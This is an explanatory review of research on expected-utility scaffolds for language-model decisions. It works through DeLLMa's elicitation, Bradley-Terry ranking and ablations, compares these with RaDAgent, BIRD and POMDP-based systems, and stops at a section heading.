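# Do expected-utility scaffolds make language models decide better than direct prompting?

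## What is compared: asking for a decision and computing one

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People now ask LLMs for decisions as well as information. For example, a farmer can paste in a market report and last year's yields and ask which fruit to plant. The obvious procedure is direct prompting, in which the user gives the model the goal, the options and the context, and takes the option it names.

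Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, suggests a less direct procedure. The model estimates such things as how likely a good season is and how desirable each outcome would be. An ordinary computer program, rather than the model, then combines these estimates and selects the option that does best on average. A pipeline that works this way is called an expected-utility scaffold, where a scaffold is software that surrounds a language model and steers its use. Researchers have been building scaffolds of this and related kinds since about 2023 and testing them against direct prompting. Their results are harder to compare than the similar terms in their papers suggest.

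### The calculation

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, set out the decision problem in the standard way. The options are the actions open to the person deciding. A state is a way the unknown part of the world could turn out that affects how good an option is, such as next season's weather. Each state has a probability, given the information at hand. A utility is a number for how good it is, for that person, to have taken a particular option in a particular state. The rule is then to choose the action a that maximises

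EU(a) = Σₛ p(s) × U(s, a)

where the sum runs over all the states s.

Suppose the farmer has two options, avocados and apples, and there are two states, a good year and a bad one. For now, we use money earned in place of utility.

| | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Avocado | 100 | 20 |
| Apple | 70 | 60 |

If the probability p of a good year is 0.6, avocados have an expected value of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 and apples have 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66, so avocados are slightly better. If p is 0.5, the values are 60 and 65, so apples are better. The two crops have equal expected value when 20 + 80p = 60 + 10p, which gives p = 4/7, or about 0.57.

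Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that expected utilities are linear in the probabilities, so the best action changes only at particular thresholds. If this farmer forecasts 0.9 when the true probability is 0.6, the forecast still leads to the right crop, but the smaller error of forecasting 0.6 when the true probability is 0.5 leads to the wrong one because it crosses the threshold.

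The threshold depends on the utilities. If an income of 20 would mean losing the farm, its utility is well below 20. Setting that utility at −40 raises the threshold to 10/13, about 0.77, so the forecast of 0.6 that favoured avocados now favours apples. The arithmetic is trivial in both cases, but obtaining the inputs is hard. Obtaining a probability or a utility from a model by questions, rankings or comparisons is called elicitation.

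### Ways of asking

Experiments on scaffolds compare them with direct prompting, and some versions of direct prompting are stronger than others. The simplest is called zero-shot because the prompt contains no solved examples. Liu and colleagues run it at temperature 0, where temperature controls how randomly the model chooses its words.

Self-consistency uses the same prompt at a higher temperature (0.5 in DeLLMa), collects several answers and takes the majority vote. This removes much of the random variation but doesn't correct a bias that most of the answers share. If a model chooses avocados in seven answers out of ten because the market report describes them favourably, the majority vote will be for avocados even more often than a single answer would be.

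In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Marom (2026), in *UtilityMax Prompting*, describes the simplest form as an instruction to reason step by step, and a fuller form as one that adds example questions with their solutions. Liu and colleagues found no standard version for decisions, so they made one: the model lists the unknown factors, judges how likely each is, and then decides. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) goes further, using a prompt that tells the model to compute the expected value of each choice itself. A worked case in one version of that prompt compares a certain cost of 50 with a 20% chance of losing 300. The expected values are −50 and −60, so the model should pay the 50. A model that follows this instruction does everything the program in a scaffold would do, except that nothing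 forces its final answer to agree with its arithmetic.

Developers train reasoning models to produce a long internal chain of this sort without being asked. Liu and colleagues tested an early one, OpenAI's o1-preview, but left it out of their main comparison because they could not hold the underlying model constant. Many newer models have an adjustable level of reasoning, so researchers can compare levels within the same model. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, giving the same models the same problems at different levels. On the simplest problems, GPT-5.5 made no errors at medium effort but substantial errors with reasoning off. "Direct prompting" in a 2024 paper and in a 2026 paper can therefore be very different baselines, and a scaffold's advantage over the older one may not hold against the newer one.

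### Who supplies what

The scaffolds differ at least as much as the baselines do. Every calculated decision needs a source of probabilities, a source of utilities and something that makes the choice. Researchers apply the labels "decision-theoretic", "rational" and "Bayesian" to systems that fill these roles in quite different ways.

In DeLLMa the model provides both the probabilities and the utilities, and a program chooses. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) also uses a program, but only for probabilities. The model proposes relevant factors and gives coarse judgments of likelihood, and the program fits a Bayesian network (a set of variables with probability tables linking them) to those judgments. BIRD has no utility function, and when it has to decide, it takes the most probable outcome. That is sensible for many questions, but it can go wrong in the farm example. Avocados are the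 better crop exactly when the year is good, so a farmer who picks the crop more likely to do better plants avocados once p passes 0.5, whereas the expected-utility rule requires p to pass 4/7. At p = 0.55, avocados are more likely to be the better crop, but apples have the higher expected value, 65.5 against 64.

By contrast, *Rational Decision-Making Agent with Learning Internal Utility Judgment* (Ye, Cong and colleagues, 2023) describes a system, RaDAgent, that uses utilities but assigns no probabilities to states of the world. RaDAgent has a model compare pairs of attempts at a task, converts the wins and losses into Elo scores (the rating method used in chess), which the paper treats as utilities, and selects the attempt whose final step has the highest score. In Marom's method, a person writes the utility function as a formula. The model then estimates each term, calculates the expected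 utility of each candidate answer and picks one, all within a single prompt and without an outside program to enforce the result.

When decisions come in sequence, an early move can be worth making for what it reveals. The usual formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the decision maker chooses repeatedly but sees only noisy observations of a hidden state. The decision maker keeps a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything observed so far, and an algorithm called a planner searches for the best course of action from there. In *Tru-POMDP* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model suggests where hidden objects might be and what a household robot's owner probably wants, and a planner picks the robot's moves. *Bellman Language Models* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) estimates the probabilities from logs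 of past conversations and takes the costs from whoever deploys the system. A solver computes the moves in advance, and the language model handles the turns that the solution does not cover.

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) reverses this division of work. A program updates the belief state using a POMDP supplied beforehand, and the language model receives only the resulting probabilities and selects the action. *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025) treats the language model as the POMDP agent, so the model both maintains the beliefs and chooses the action.

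| System | Probabilities | Utilities | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLLMa, Liu and colleagues | Model, as verbal likelihoods | Model, through rankings | Program |
| BIRD, Feng and colleagues | Model's coarse judgments plus a fitted network | None | Program, by highest probability |
| RaDAgent, Ye and colleagues | None over states | Model, through pairwise comparisons | Program, by highest score |
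| UtilityMax, Marom | Model | Person, as a formula | Model |
| Tru-POMDP, Tang and colleagues | Model's hypotheses plus Bayesian updating | Designers | Planner |
| Bellman language models, Vatsa and Eiers | Counts from logs | Whoever deploys the system | Planner |
| Belief-State Engine, Chattopadhayay and Halder | Program, from a given POMDP | Rewards in the given POMDP | Model |

These differences limit what any one experiment can establish. If DeLLMa beats direct prompting, that supports taking the choice away from the model, but it is not evidence for UtilityMax, which leaves the choice to the model. A good result for the Belief-State Engine would suggest that the model's weakness was in tracking the evidence, and that it can be left to choose when given sound probabilities.

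In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish comparisons of models under one fixed setup from comparisons of complete systems, and argue that the two answer different questions even when they use the same benchmark. This distinction also matters for scaffolds. Running GPT-4 with and without DeLLMa tests the scaffold on that model, but running DeLLMa on GPT-4 against o1-preview compares two complete systems, so a gap in their scores could come from the model or the scaffold.

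### Keeping score

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of problems in which a system picks the option that was best in hindsight. In DeLLMa's farming task, the utility of a fruit is its price times its yield in the following year, and the correct answer is the fruit with the highest utility. This answer key is objective, but it depends partly on luck. At p = 0.6, avocados are the right decision, yet choosing them will count as an error in four years out of ten. When p is between 0.5 and 4/7, choosing avocados is the wrong policy because apples have the higher expected value, but it scores higher on accuracy because avocados win more often.

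Normalised utility is also calculated in hindsight, but it gives more credit for near misses. It divides what the chosen option earned by what the best option would have earned, so apples in a good year score 0.7 and avocados in a bad year score 0.33.

Regret takes the luck out. It is the expected loss of the chosen option minus the expected loss of the best option, both under the true probabilities. Sun and colleagues write it as

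R = L(â, p\*) − L(a\*, p\*)

where L is expected loss, â is the option the model chose, a\* is the best option and p\* is the true probability. In the crop example loss is just negative earnings. If the true probability of a good year is 0.5, planting avocados has a regret of 65 − 60 = 5, whatever the weather then does. To make problems with different stakes comparable, Sun and colleagues divide by the largest regret possible in any single state, which here is 40 (avocados in a bad year), giving 0.125. They also split regret into a part from wrong beliefs and a part from the choice, by way of the belief-implied action, the option that would be best if the model's reported probabilities were true. The price of all this is that the experimenter has to know the true probabilities, which usually means artificial problems.

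Calibration applies to forecasts, not choices. A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about six in ten of the years to which it gives a 0.6 chance of being good should turn out good. Liu and colleagues report calibration as expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. They also report negative log-likelihood, which grows as the forecast assigns less probability to what happened. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without helping to distinguish good years from bad, for example by answering 0.6 every year in a region where six years in ten are good.

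Consistency means making the same choice whenever the decision problem is the same, however it is worded. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) constructs sets of equivalent instructions to test this. One instruction is to act if the probability p is above 33%, another is that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third is that acting amounts to a bet at 2:1 odds. These are equivalent for an expected-utility maximiser, because acting has the higher expected utility when 2p > 1 − p, or p > 1/3. Chattopadhayay and Halder raise the same issue for sequences. A language model can act differently after two histories that justify the same belief state, because the histories are worded differently.

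Researchers also check whether a model's choices fit the probabilities it reports. Yamin and colleagues elicit the two in separate conversations, so that stating a belief cannot influence the action. A mismatch may then mean that the model chooses using a different probability from the one it reports. Consistency does not guarantee good decisions, since a farmer who plants apples every year regardless of the forecast is also consistent.

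The literature supports three positions on who should make the final choice. The first is that a program should choose, because a model can supply usable likelihoods and preferences, but it is better to weigh them openly with explicit rules. Liu and colleagues argue this for single decisions, and Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue it for the software layer that directs models and tools. The second is that a planner should choose, because decisions come in sequence and an algorithm can work out what each move is likely to lead to later. Tang and colleagues and Vatsa and Eiers use algorithms this way. The third is that a capable model should choose, because its decisions may already follow from its own beliefs. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found this to be approximately true of models deciding whether to take on tasks they might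 fail.

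## The case for letting a program choose: DeLLMa

DeLLMa is still among the most detailed cases for having a program make the choice instead of the language model. Liu and colleagues designed it for single, high-stakes decisions in which a person must pick one option from a short list. It doesn't cover sequences of decisions or mixtures of options, such as a portfolio of shares.

### The argument

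People often decide badly under uncertainty when they have no formal method, and decision theory offers them one. Liu and colleagues propose using decision theory with language models too, because they see similar faults in them. They argue that a model asked directly for a decision tends to echo the tone of the text supplied with the question. If the market report is favorable to a crop, the model recommends that crop. It considers only sporadically, if at all, what would happen if the drought ended or the price fell. They first wrote that direct prompting "yields poor results" on such problems, and later softened this to "can yield".

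The wrong answers they publish partly fit this description. In one problem, the farmer must choose between apples and grapefruit. GPT-4, asked directly, multiplied the current yield by the current price, got $4,636 an acre for apples and roughly $11,100 for grapefruit, and recommended grapefruit. The right answer was apples. Liu and colleagues attribute the error to GPT-4 assuming that a grapefruit price inflated by the previous year's extreme weather would last.

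A choice between avocados and grapes is a clearer case of echoing. GPT-4 noted that forecasters expected more grapes, that wildfires had cut avocado production, and that grapes had the higher yield per acre, and it concluded that grapes were more profitable. But the figures in the prompt show that avocados, at 2.87 tons an acre and $2,430 a ton, bring in $6,974 an acre, while grapes, at 6.92 tons and $908, bring in $6,283. Avocados were also the right answer for the following year, so GPT-4 would have done better here just to multiply yield by price, whereas in the grapefruit problem it calculated correctly but forecast naively. In an answer about shares, it said that the chipmaker AMD tended to rise from November to December, but cited as evidence a fall from 69.61 to 68.09.

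The other half of the argument is that a scaffold makes decisions easier to audit. When a model names a crop and lists some reasons, a reader can't tell which reasons mattered, or whether any did. A scaffold records each forecast and each utility separately, then calculates the choice from them. A farmer who thinks the drought forecast is too pessimistic can change that one number and see whether the recommendation changes.

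### From a prompt to a choice

The procedure begins with a list of latent factors, which are unknowns that will affect how well the options turn out. For a farmer deciding between apples and avocados, there are six: the climate, supply-chain disruption, and changes in each fruit's price and yield. Each factor has a few possible values. In the farming problems there are three, which for the climate are "continued drought", "mild improvement" and "significant improvement".

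A state consists of one value for every factor, so k factors with ℓ values each give ℓᵏ states. Six factors with three values each give 729 states. A choice among all seven fruits in the experiments involves 16 factors and about 43 million states. That is too many to list, so the program uses a sample.

To get the probabilities it needs for sampling, DeLLMa has the model label each value of a factor with one of six phrases, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The program replaces each phrase with a number and divides by the total, so that the probabilities for each factor sum to one. GPT-4 labeled continued drought very likely, mild improvement somewhat likely and significant improvement unlikely. If those phrases stood for 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 (illustrative values), the probabilities would be 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The division can flatten a forecast considerably, here reducing an outcome the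 model labeled very likely to an even chance.

The program then treats the factors as independent, which means that the probability of a state is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

π(f₁, …, fₖ | C) = π₁(f₁ | C) × … × πₖ(fₖ | C)

where C is the context in the prompt. Liu and colleagues make this assumption for computational simplicity. It lets the program build a state by drawing one value for each factor, but the draws can produce strange worlds. One state in Liu and colleagues' sample prompt combines a significant improvement in the climate with falling yields and falling prices for both fruits. In real markets a poor harvest tends to push prices up, which steadies the grower's revenue, and independent draws ignore this.

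Next, the program pairs every sampled state with every option. With 64 states and two fruits, this gives 128 state-action pairs, each describing one fruit planted in one possible future. All options share the same states, so no fruit looks better just because its states had better weather.

The program then shuffles the pairs and presents them in overlapping minibatches of 32, and the model ranks the futures in each minibatch from best to worst in light of the farmer's goal. Liu and colleagues used a 25% overlap for farming, so neighbouring minibatches share eight pairs, which provide a common reference for comparing results across minibatches.

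DeLLMa can turn a ranking into pairwise preferences in two ways. DeLLMa-Pairs records that each item beats everything below it, which yields 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 comparisons from one minibatch. DeLLMa-Top1 records only that the winner beats the other 31 and treats the rest as equal. This discards information, but it may be safer if the model can spot the best outcome but can't sensibly order the poor ones. A simpler version, DeLLMa-Naive, draws 50 samples in total, doesn't share states between options, and ranks everything in a single batch.

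From the comparisons the program fits a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method from 1952 for turning wins and losses into scores. It gives each item i a score uᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability

P(i ≻ j) = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(uᵢ) + exp(uⱼ))

The chance that one item beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. Equal scores give even chances, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring item a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. The program looks for the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable, and DeLLMa uses these scores as utilities.

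The last step is ordinary code. For each option a, the program averages the scores over the n sampled states:

EU(a) ≈ (1/n) × Σᵢ u(sᵢ, a)

It then returns the option with the highest average. The formula contains no probabilities because likelier states already appear more often in the sample.

### What the experiments found

For the farming problems, Liu and colleagues used a September 2021 US Department of Agriculture report on the fruit market. They had each model condense it from 8,721 words to under 700, checked the summaries for errors, and added Californian price and yield figures. There are 120 farming problems, one for every set of two or more of the seven fruits. The 120 stock problems use seven shares and funds in the same way. The model receives 24 monthly prices for each and picks one to buy on 1 December 2023 and sell on 29 December.

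The main experiments used a November 2023 version of GPT-4, so they show what scaffolds did for models of that period. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tabulate the GPT-4 accuracies in *DecisionFlow*, where they compare DeLLMa with their own scaffold. The costs below are Liu and colleagues' figures for a farming problem with four fruits.

| Method | Farming accuracy | Stock accuracy | Model calls | Tokens |
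|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 27.5% | 27.5% | 1 | 495 |
| Self-consistency | 27.5% | 25.8% | 5 | 2,477 |
| Chain of thought | 38.3% | 23.3% | 3 | 1,946 |
| DeLLMa-Top1 | 66.7% | 62.5% | 10 | 20,639 |
| DeLLMa-Pairs | 70.0% | 61.7% | 10 | 20,639 |

In the farming problems, DeLLMa-Pairs did much better than zero-shot prompting, finding the best fruit 84 times out of 120 compared with 33.

Liu and colleagues report that DeLLMa increases accuracy by up to 40%, which appears to mean percentage points averaged over problems of all sizes. On the farming problems, DeLLMa-Pairs beats zero-shot prompting by 42.5 points, a relative increase of about 155%. It beats chain of thought, a stronger baseline for farming, by about 32 points.

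Accuracy also varied widely with the number of options, which the average doesn't show. According to Chen and colleagues' breakdown, with two fruits GPT-4 got 13 of 21 problems right when asked directly and 19 with DeLLMa-Pairs. With five fruits it got none of the 21 right when asked directly and 16 with DeLLMa-Pairs. Getting none right is worse than guessing, so the direct answers must have favoured particular wrong fruits, and taking a majority vote over several direct answers didn't help. DeLLMa itself did poorly with six fruits, getting only one of seven problems right, although it got six of seven right with six stocks.

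On stocks, Top1 got 75 answers correct and Pairs got 74. Liu and colleagues suggest that Top1 did better because the lower part of the model's ranking is mostly invented in a volatile market, so it is better to ignore it. That may be so, but a difference of one answer is weak evidence. The farming results give slightly better grounds for using the whole ranking, since Pairs beat Top1 there by four problems and was consistently ahead as Liu and colleagues varied the sample size.

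DeLLMa-Naive clearly beat the baselines on farming and only slightly on stocks. It used about as many tokens as self-consistency, so the advantage on farming is not just a matter of spending more. Spending more did help, however. In the farming problems, going from 16 to 64 states per option raised DeLLMa's accuracy with GPT-4 from 60.0% to 73.3%, at four times the tokens. (The 73.3% comes from Liu and colleagues' comparison with o1-preview. The setting appears to be the same one that produced 70.0% in the main results, so two runs of DeLLMa can probably differ by four problems or so.)

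With 64 states, DeLLMa uses about 42 times as many tokens as a zero-shot prompt. The paper's table probably slightly understates the number of model calls, because it lists one for DeLLMa-Naive, which needs a forecast as well as a ranking. Liu and colleagues put DeLLMa's cost at $0.09 to $0.37 per decision, which hardly matters to someone choosing a crop for ten acres.

DeLLMa also helped the other two models tested, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5, but they remained well behind GPT-4. On the farming problems, with 16 states per option, Claude 3 reached 40.8% and Gemini 1.5 reached 47.5%, against GPT-4's 60.0%. But Chen and colleagues found that a newer model, GPT-4o, did worse on the farming problems with DeLLMa than without it.

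### Which part produces the gain

DeLLMa differs from direct prompting by adding a forecast, a set of imagined futures, many comparisons between them, and a program that makes the choice. Liu and colleagues' own tests of these components suggest that weighing outcomes by their probability is not what counts, although the name "expected-utility scaffold" implies that it is.

The chain-of-thought baseline includes much of DeLLMa's forecasting step, since it has GPT-4 judge the unknown factors before deciding. This raised accuracy from 27.5% to 38.3% on farming and lowered it slightly on stocks. Most of DeLLMa's advantage therefore comes from the steps after the model states its beliefs.

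An ablation, an experiment that removes or alters only one component, supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues replaced DeLLMa's forecasts on the farming problems with equal probabilities for every value. In a second variant they dropped one factor at random, and in a third they added redundant or unrepresentative factors. All three variants used 16 states per option.

| Forecast | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.5 |
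|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 60.0% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
| Equal probabilities | 58.3% | 32.5% | 45.8% |
| One factor missing | 55.0% | 34.2% | 42.5% |
| Extra factors | 56.7% | 35.8% | 45.8% |

Without the forecast, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 each got two fewer of the 120 problems right, and Claude 3 got ten fewer. A difference of two problems is smaller than the apparent variation between runs. Liu and colleagues conclude that DeLLMa is robust to poor forecasts with GPT-4 and Gemini, and that forecasting is beneficial overall. Calling the system robust is fair, but if removing the forecast has little effect with those two models, the forecast isn't the source of DeLLMa's advantage with them.

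The forecasts may have contained too little information to matter. Liu and colleagues tested them against what had actually happened to each factor. They report an expected calibration error of 0.062 for GPT-4, 0.064 for Gemini 1.5 and 0.142 for Claude 3, which they call reasonable. They also scored the same forecasts against randomly chosen outcomes. Over 100 trials, GPT-4's error averaged 0.135, with a standard deviation of 0.092. Its real error is less than one standard deviation better than that average, and the same holds for the other two models. Liu and colleagues also compare the forecasts with one that gives every value equal probability, to which they assign an error of 0.333. That figure is hard to interpret, because if exactly one of three values comes true, a forecast of one third for each is calibrated by construction.

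The negative log-likelihoods are more informative. Lower is better, and a forecaster who gives each of three values a probability of one third scores ln 3, or about 1.10. GPT-4 scored 1.11, Gemini 1.5 scored 1.09 and Claude 3 scored 1.20. If Liu and colleagues used natural logarithms, as is usual, none of the models forecast the fruit market noticeably better than someone with no information, and Claude 3 did worse. Unsurprisingly, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 lost little when equal probabilities replaced their forecasts. Claude 3's result is puzzling because its forecasts were the worst, yet it lost the most when they were replaced.

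In these experiments, probabilities contributed very little to DeLLMa's lead over direct prompting in 2024. But the ablation can't show that probabilities don't matter to a scaffold, because the experiments didn't test DeLLMa with good forecasts, and a scaffold that had them might gain a lot.

That leaves the ranking of imagined futures and the averaging. Liu and colleagues would say that the imagined futures matter most, because they force the model to consider what it otherwise ignores. This is plausible, but the equal-probability result makes it less certain. When every price and yield is as likely to rise as to fall, the forecast gives no reason to prefer one fruit to another. Any preference must then come from the judgments the model makes while ranking, and it makes them with the same report and figures that the zero-shot prompt contains. (The ranking prompt normally repeats the model's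 likelihood phrases, and Liu and colleagues don't make clear whether they removed them for this variant.) The futures may prompt better reasoning, or the ranking format may just bring out a different rule of thumb about fruit that happened to suit 2022. Since all 120 problems draw on that year's results, a better rule of thumb would improve the model's choices on many of them.

The published record of the apple and grapefruit problem gives some support to the less flattering reading. DeLLMa correctly chose apples, but GPT-4 gave its highest rank to planting apples in a future where the apple price rises and the apple yield stays the same, while grapefruit's price and yield both rise. Grapefruit had been earning about 2.4 times as much per acre, and it would earn even more in that future. In its explanation, GPT-4 cited the stable yield of apples as a strength but never compared the two crops'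 revenues. In its explanation for the avocado and grape problem, it mentioned an increase in avocado yield and, one sentence later, a decrease.

A reader can find these flaws only because DeLLMa leaves a record, which supports the auditing argument. But the program uses only the order of the items and ignores the explanations, so a reader who finds a bad explanation can't tell how much the final choice depended on it. With 64 states and four fruits, the reader also has 256 scored combinations to check.

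DeLLMa's three variants all use both the sampled futures and the program, so comparing them can't show where the benefit comes from. Two other experiments would help. The first would show the model the sampled futures and let it choose a fruit itself. If this worked as well as DeLLMa, the benefit would come from the what-if reasoning, and the program would be unnecessary. The second would have the model compare the fruits directly many times, without the futures, and let the program count the wins. If this worked as well as DeLLMa, the benefit would come from comparison and aggregation.

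### Do the rankings match what people want?

Liu and colleagues tested the ranking step against human judgment. Annotators saw two state-action pairs at a time, in shuffled order, and chose the preferable one or answered "uncertain". In the October 2024 preprint, the annotators were the authors themselves. GPT-4 agreed with them 70.4% of the time, Gemini 1.5 69.6% and Claude 3 65.3%. The annotators agreed with one another 77.5% of the time.

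For the published version, Liu and colleagues added five outside volunteers and collected 412 annotations. GPT-4's agreement with people fell slightly, to 68.4%, but agreement between people fell much further, to 67.0% (±6.3 points). The researchers take this to mean that the model does as well as a person would. The figures support that, but human agreement is a weak standard here. If two people looking at the same pair of farming futures disagree a third of the time, either the question is ambiguous or the people are guessing. Averaging over hundreds of comparisons will smooth out random disagreement, but it won't correct an error that runs through most of the rankings, such as judging by price per ton without accounting for yield.

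Human preference is also a strange standard for these problems. The answer key counts only price times yield, so an annotator comparing two futures is estimating which brings in more money, a question with a correct answer. Comparing the model's rankings with actual revenues would have tested them more directly.

### Is the average score an expected utility?

DeLLMa's use of expected-utility theory needs more scrutiny than it has received, because averaging utilities only makes sense if they measure how much better one outcome is than another. A ranking gives only the order of the outcomes, so utilities of 100, 70 and 60 would produce the same ranking as 100, 99 and 3.

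John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory, set out in the 1940s, derives the missing information from choices between gambles. Suppose someone can have 60 for certain, or a gamble that pays 100 with probability q and 20 otherwise. The value of q at which they like both options equally determines the utility of 60 relative to the utilities of 20 and 100. DeLLMa asks the model only about single futures, never about gambles.

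The Bradley-Terry model could in principle make up for this. If the language model made more mistakes when two outcomes were close in value, and its error rate followed the formula given earlier, then the fitted scores would be proportional to the true utilities (up to an added constant), and averaging them would be correct. But learning an error rate requires asking the same question repeatedly, and DeLLMa compares most pairs of outcomes at most once.

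The comparisons drawn from a single ranking are also always consistent, so doubling all the scores always makes them more probable, and the best fit has infinitely wide gaps between scores. Software gets a finite answer by penalising large scores or stopping early. Within a minibatch, the gap between two scores then depends mostly on how many items lie between them, and hardly at all on how much better one outcome is than the other.

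The earlier example with two crops shows what can go wrong. From best to worst, the four outcomes are avocados in a good year (100), apples in a good year (70), apples in a bad year (60) and avocados in a bad year (20). Avocados therefore rank first and last, and apples rank second and third. The fitted scores are symmetrical about their midpoint, so the two crops tie when good and bad years are equally likely. If a good year is more likely than a bad one, avocados score higher.

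The correct threshold is 4/7, and it rises to about 0.77 if a bad year with avocados would mean losing the farm (a utility of −40). The ranking doesn't change, so the ranking method's threshold stays at 0.5. At a probability of 0.6, the method therefore still selects avocados, which have an expected utility of 44, over apples, which have 66. In this example, DeLLMa's procedure in effect selects whichever crop is more likely to do better, a rule that expected-utility theory is meant to improve on.

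The method works better than this in real runs. With 64 sampled states and several factors, there are many outcomes of intermediate value, and more of them usually fall within a large gap in value than within a small one. Rank therefore approximates value fairly well over the ordinary range, but it fails for outcomes beyond that range. A ruinous harvest that is far worse than anything else in the sample still ranks only one place below the next worst, even though a careful decision procedure ought to be most useful in such cases.

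The main experiments would not have revealed this fault because they measured accuracy. Like a ranking, accuracy does not reflect the size of a win or loss, and picking the likeliest winner can even raise it.

The ranking step also lets the model count probability a second time. The prompt shows the model its own likelihood phrases next to the futures, and in the apple and grapefruit problem GPT-4 justified its favourite partly by saying that continued drought was very likely. But the likelihood of a drought doesn't affect how good an apple harvest would be if the drought came, and the program has already allowed for it by sampling dry years more often. Favouring likely weather does little harm, because every option faces the same weather and the extra credit cancels out. The credit doesn't cancel when the model favours futures with a likely rise in the apple price, because that counts towards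 planting apples and hardly affects the case for grapefruit.

In the farming problems, DeLLMa could have avoided all this by computing the utility. The prompt gives the current price and yield of every fruit, so the model could forecast the percentage change in each and the program could calculate the revenue. If avocado prices rose by 10% and yields fell by 5%, an acre would bring in $6,974 × 1.10 × 0.95, or about $7,288. Averaging such figures over the sampled states would give a true expected revenue. DeLLMa's factors instead record only whether a price goes up or down, so the model has to supply the size of the change, combine it with the yield and compare the result with 31 other futures in a single answer.

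Direct computation would have tested the rule that DeLLMa is supposed to apply, though it would not necessarily have scored higher. For apples to overtake grapefruit, the ratio of their revenues had to shift by a factor of 2.4 within a year, and nothing in the 2021 report seems to justify predicting that. Liu and colleagues tested elicitation by ranking on farmers and investors who want only money. It makes more sense for goals that no formula captures, such as those of a farmer who also worries about water and about keeping the land in the family.

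## Other ways to make the calculation explicit: Bayesian networks, attribute scores and formal prompts

Liu and colleagues' scaffold samples possible futures, has the model rank them and averages the resulting scores, so its results don't show which of these steps a scaffold needs. Four other designs keep only some of these steps. RaDAgent keeps the comparisons without the states, and BIRD keeps the unknown factors without utilities. DecisionFlow adds up scores for each option's features, and UtilityMax Prompting puts a utility formula into the prompt and has the model do all the work.

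### Rating whole attempts

RaDAgent is for multi-step tasks, such as carrying out an instruction with a series of online tools. Earlier systems for such tasks often judged progress by a handwritten rule, which Ye and colleagues wanted to avoid because it may be wrong or unavailable. Their system has the model attempt the task many times and learns a score for each attempt from comparisons between attempts.

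After each new attempt, the model compares it with earlier ones that the program picks at random. It makes every comparison twice, with the order swapped, because a language model's judgment can depend on which item comes first. An attempt wins if the model prefers it both times, and otherwise, unless it loses both times, the program records a tie. If attempts x and y have scores vₓ and vᵧ, the expected result for x is

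E = 1 / (1 + exp(−(vₓ − vᵧ) / 173.72))

and the new score for x is vₓ + K × (R − E). Here R is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far a single result can move a score. Every attempt starts at 0, and K is 50. When two new attempts meet, E is 0.5, so the winner rises to 25 and the loser falls to −25. If the same attempt wins a rematch, E is 0.57 and it gains only about 21 more points. The formula for E is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, but RaDAgent updates the scores one comparison at a time, whereas DeLLMa fits them all at once.

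The program also uses the scores to guide its search. It gives each intermediate step a weighted average of the scores of the steps that followed it, with higher scores counting for more. It tends to start its next attempt from a high-scoring step but sometimes tries something new. After 20 rounds, it returns the highest-scoring attempt.

Ye and colleagues tested the system with GPT-3.5. In the Game of 24, the model uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. In WebShop, it looks for a product in a simulated shop and is scored on how closely its choice matches the product a person bought. ToolBench measures the share of instructions that the model completes with online tools. The baselines include Reflexion, in which the model reviews its failures before trying again; Tree of Thoughts, which searches a tree of partial solutions; and DFSDT, a tree search in which the model can abandon an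 unpromising branch.

| Method | Game of 24 | ToolBench | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, one attempt | 6% | 16.6% | 56.2 |
| Chain of thought, three attempts | 7% | 31.2% | 56.5 |
| Reflexion | 7% | 26.6% | 57.2 |
| Tree of Thoughts, breadth-first | 11% | 38.0% | 50.2 |
| Tree of Thoughts, depth-first | 14% | 45.6% | 55.6 |
| DFSDT | 29% | 50.2% | 57.3 |
| RaDAgent | 43% | 61.9% | 59.4 |

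RaDAgent also beat the best baseline by five to six points on two sets of tasks that use the live services of a film database and Spotify. Its Game of 24 result is a little uncertain. Ye and colleagues say they used K = 50, but their main result matches the 43% they report for K = 100 in a separate test, where K = 50 scored 48%. Either the main run used K = 100 or two runs with the same setting can differ by five problems out of 100. RaDAgent's lead over DFSDT, 14 problems, is larger than that difference.

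RaDAgent had the highest pass rate on ToolBench at every limit on model calls from 30 to 300, so extra calls don't explain its lead. The ratings seem to matter most. Ye and colleagues ranked the methods by the quality of their ToolBench solutions, where a lower average rank is better. RaDAgent averaged 2.19 when it returned its highest-rated attempt and 3.24 when it returned one at random, which is worse than DFSDT's 2.91. A language model probably did this ranking as well as the ratings, so some of the difference may come from similarities between the two models' judgments. A handwritten rule for the Game of 24 that preferred whichever attempt came closer to 24 solved only 26% of the problems.

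Ye and colleagues call the scores utilities, but they define success as worth 1 and failure as worth 0, so the expected utility of an attempt is just its probability of success. The best choice is then the attempt most likely to have worked. RaDAgent only has to rank the attempts correctly to find it, so its final choice avoids the trouble DeLLMa has with averaging scores from rankings. But these payoffs also leave the system no way to represent one failure as worse than another, so buying the wrong item counts the same as buying nothing.

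### Building a probability from factors

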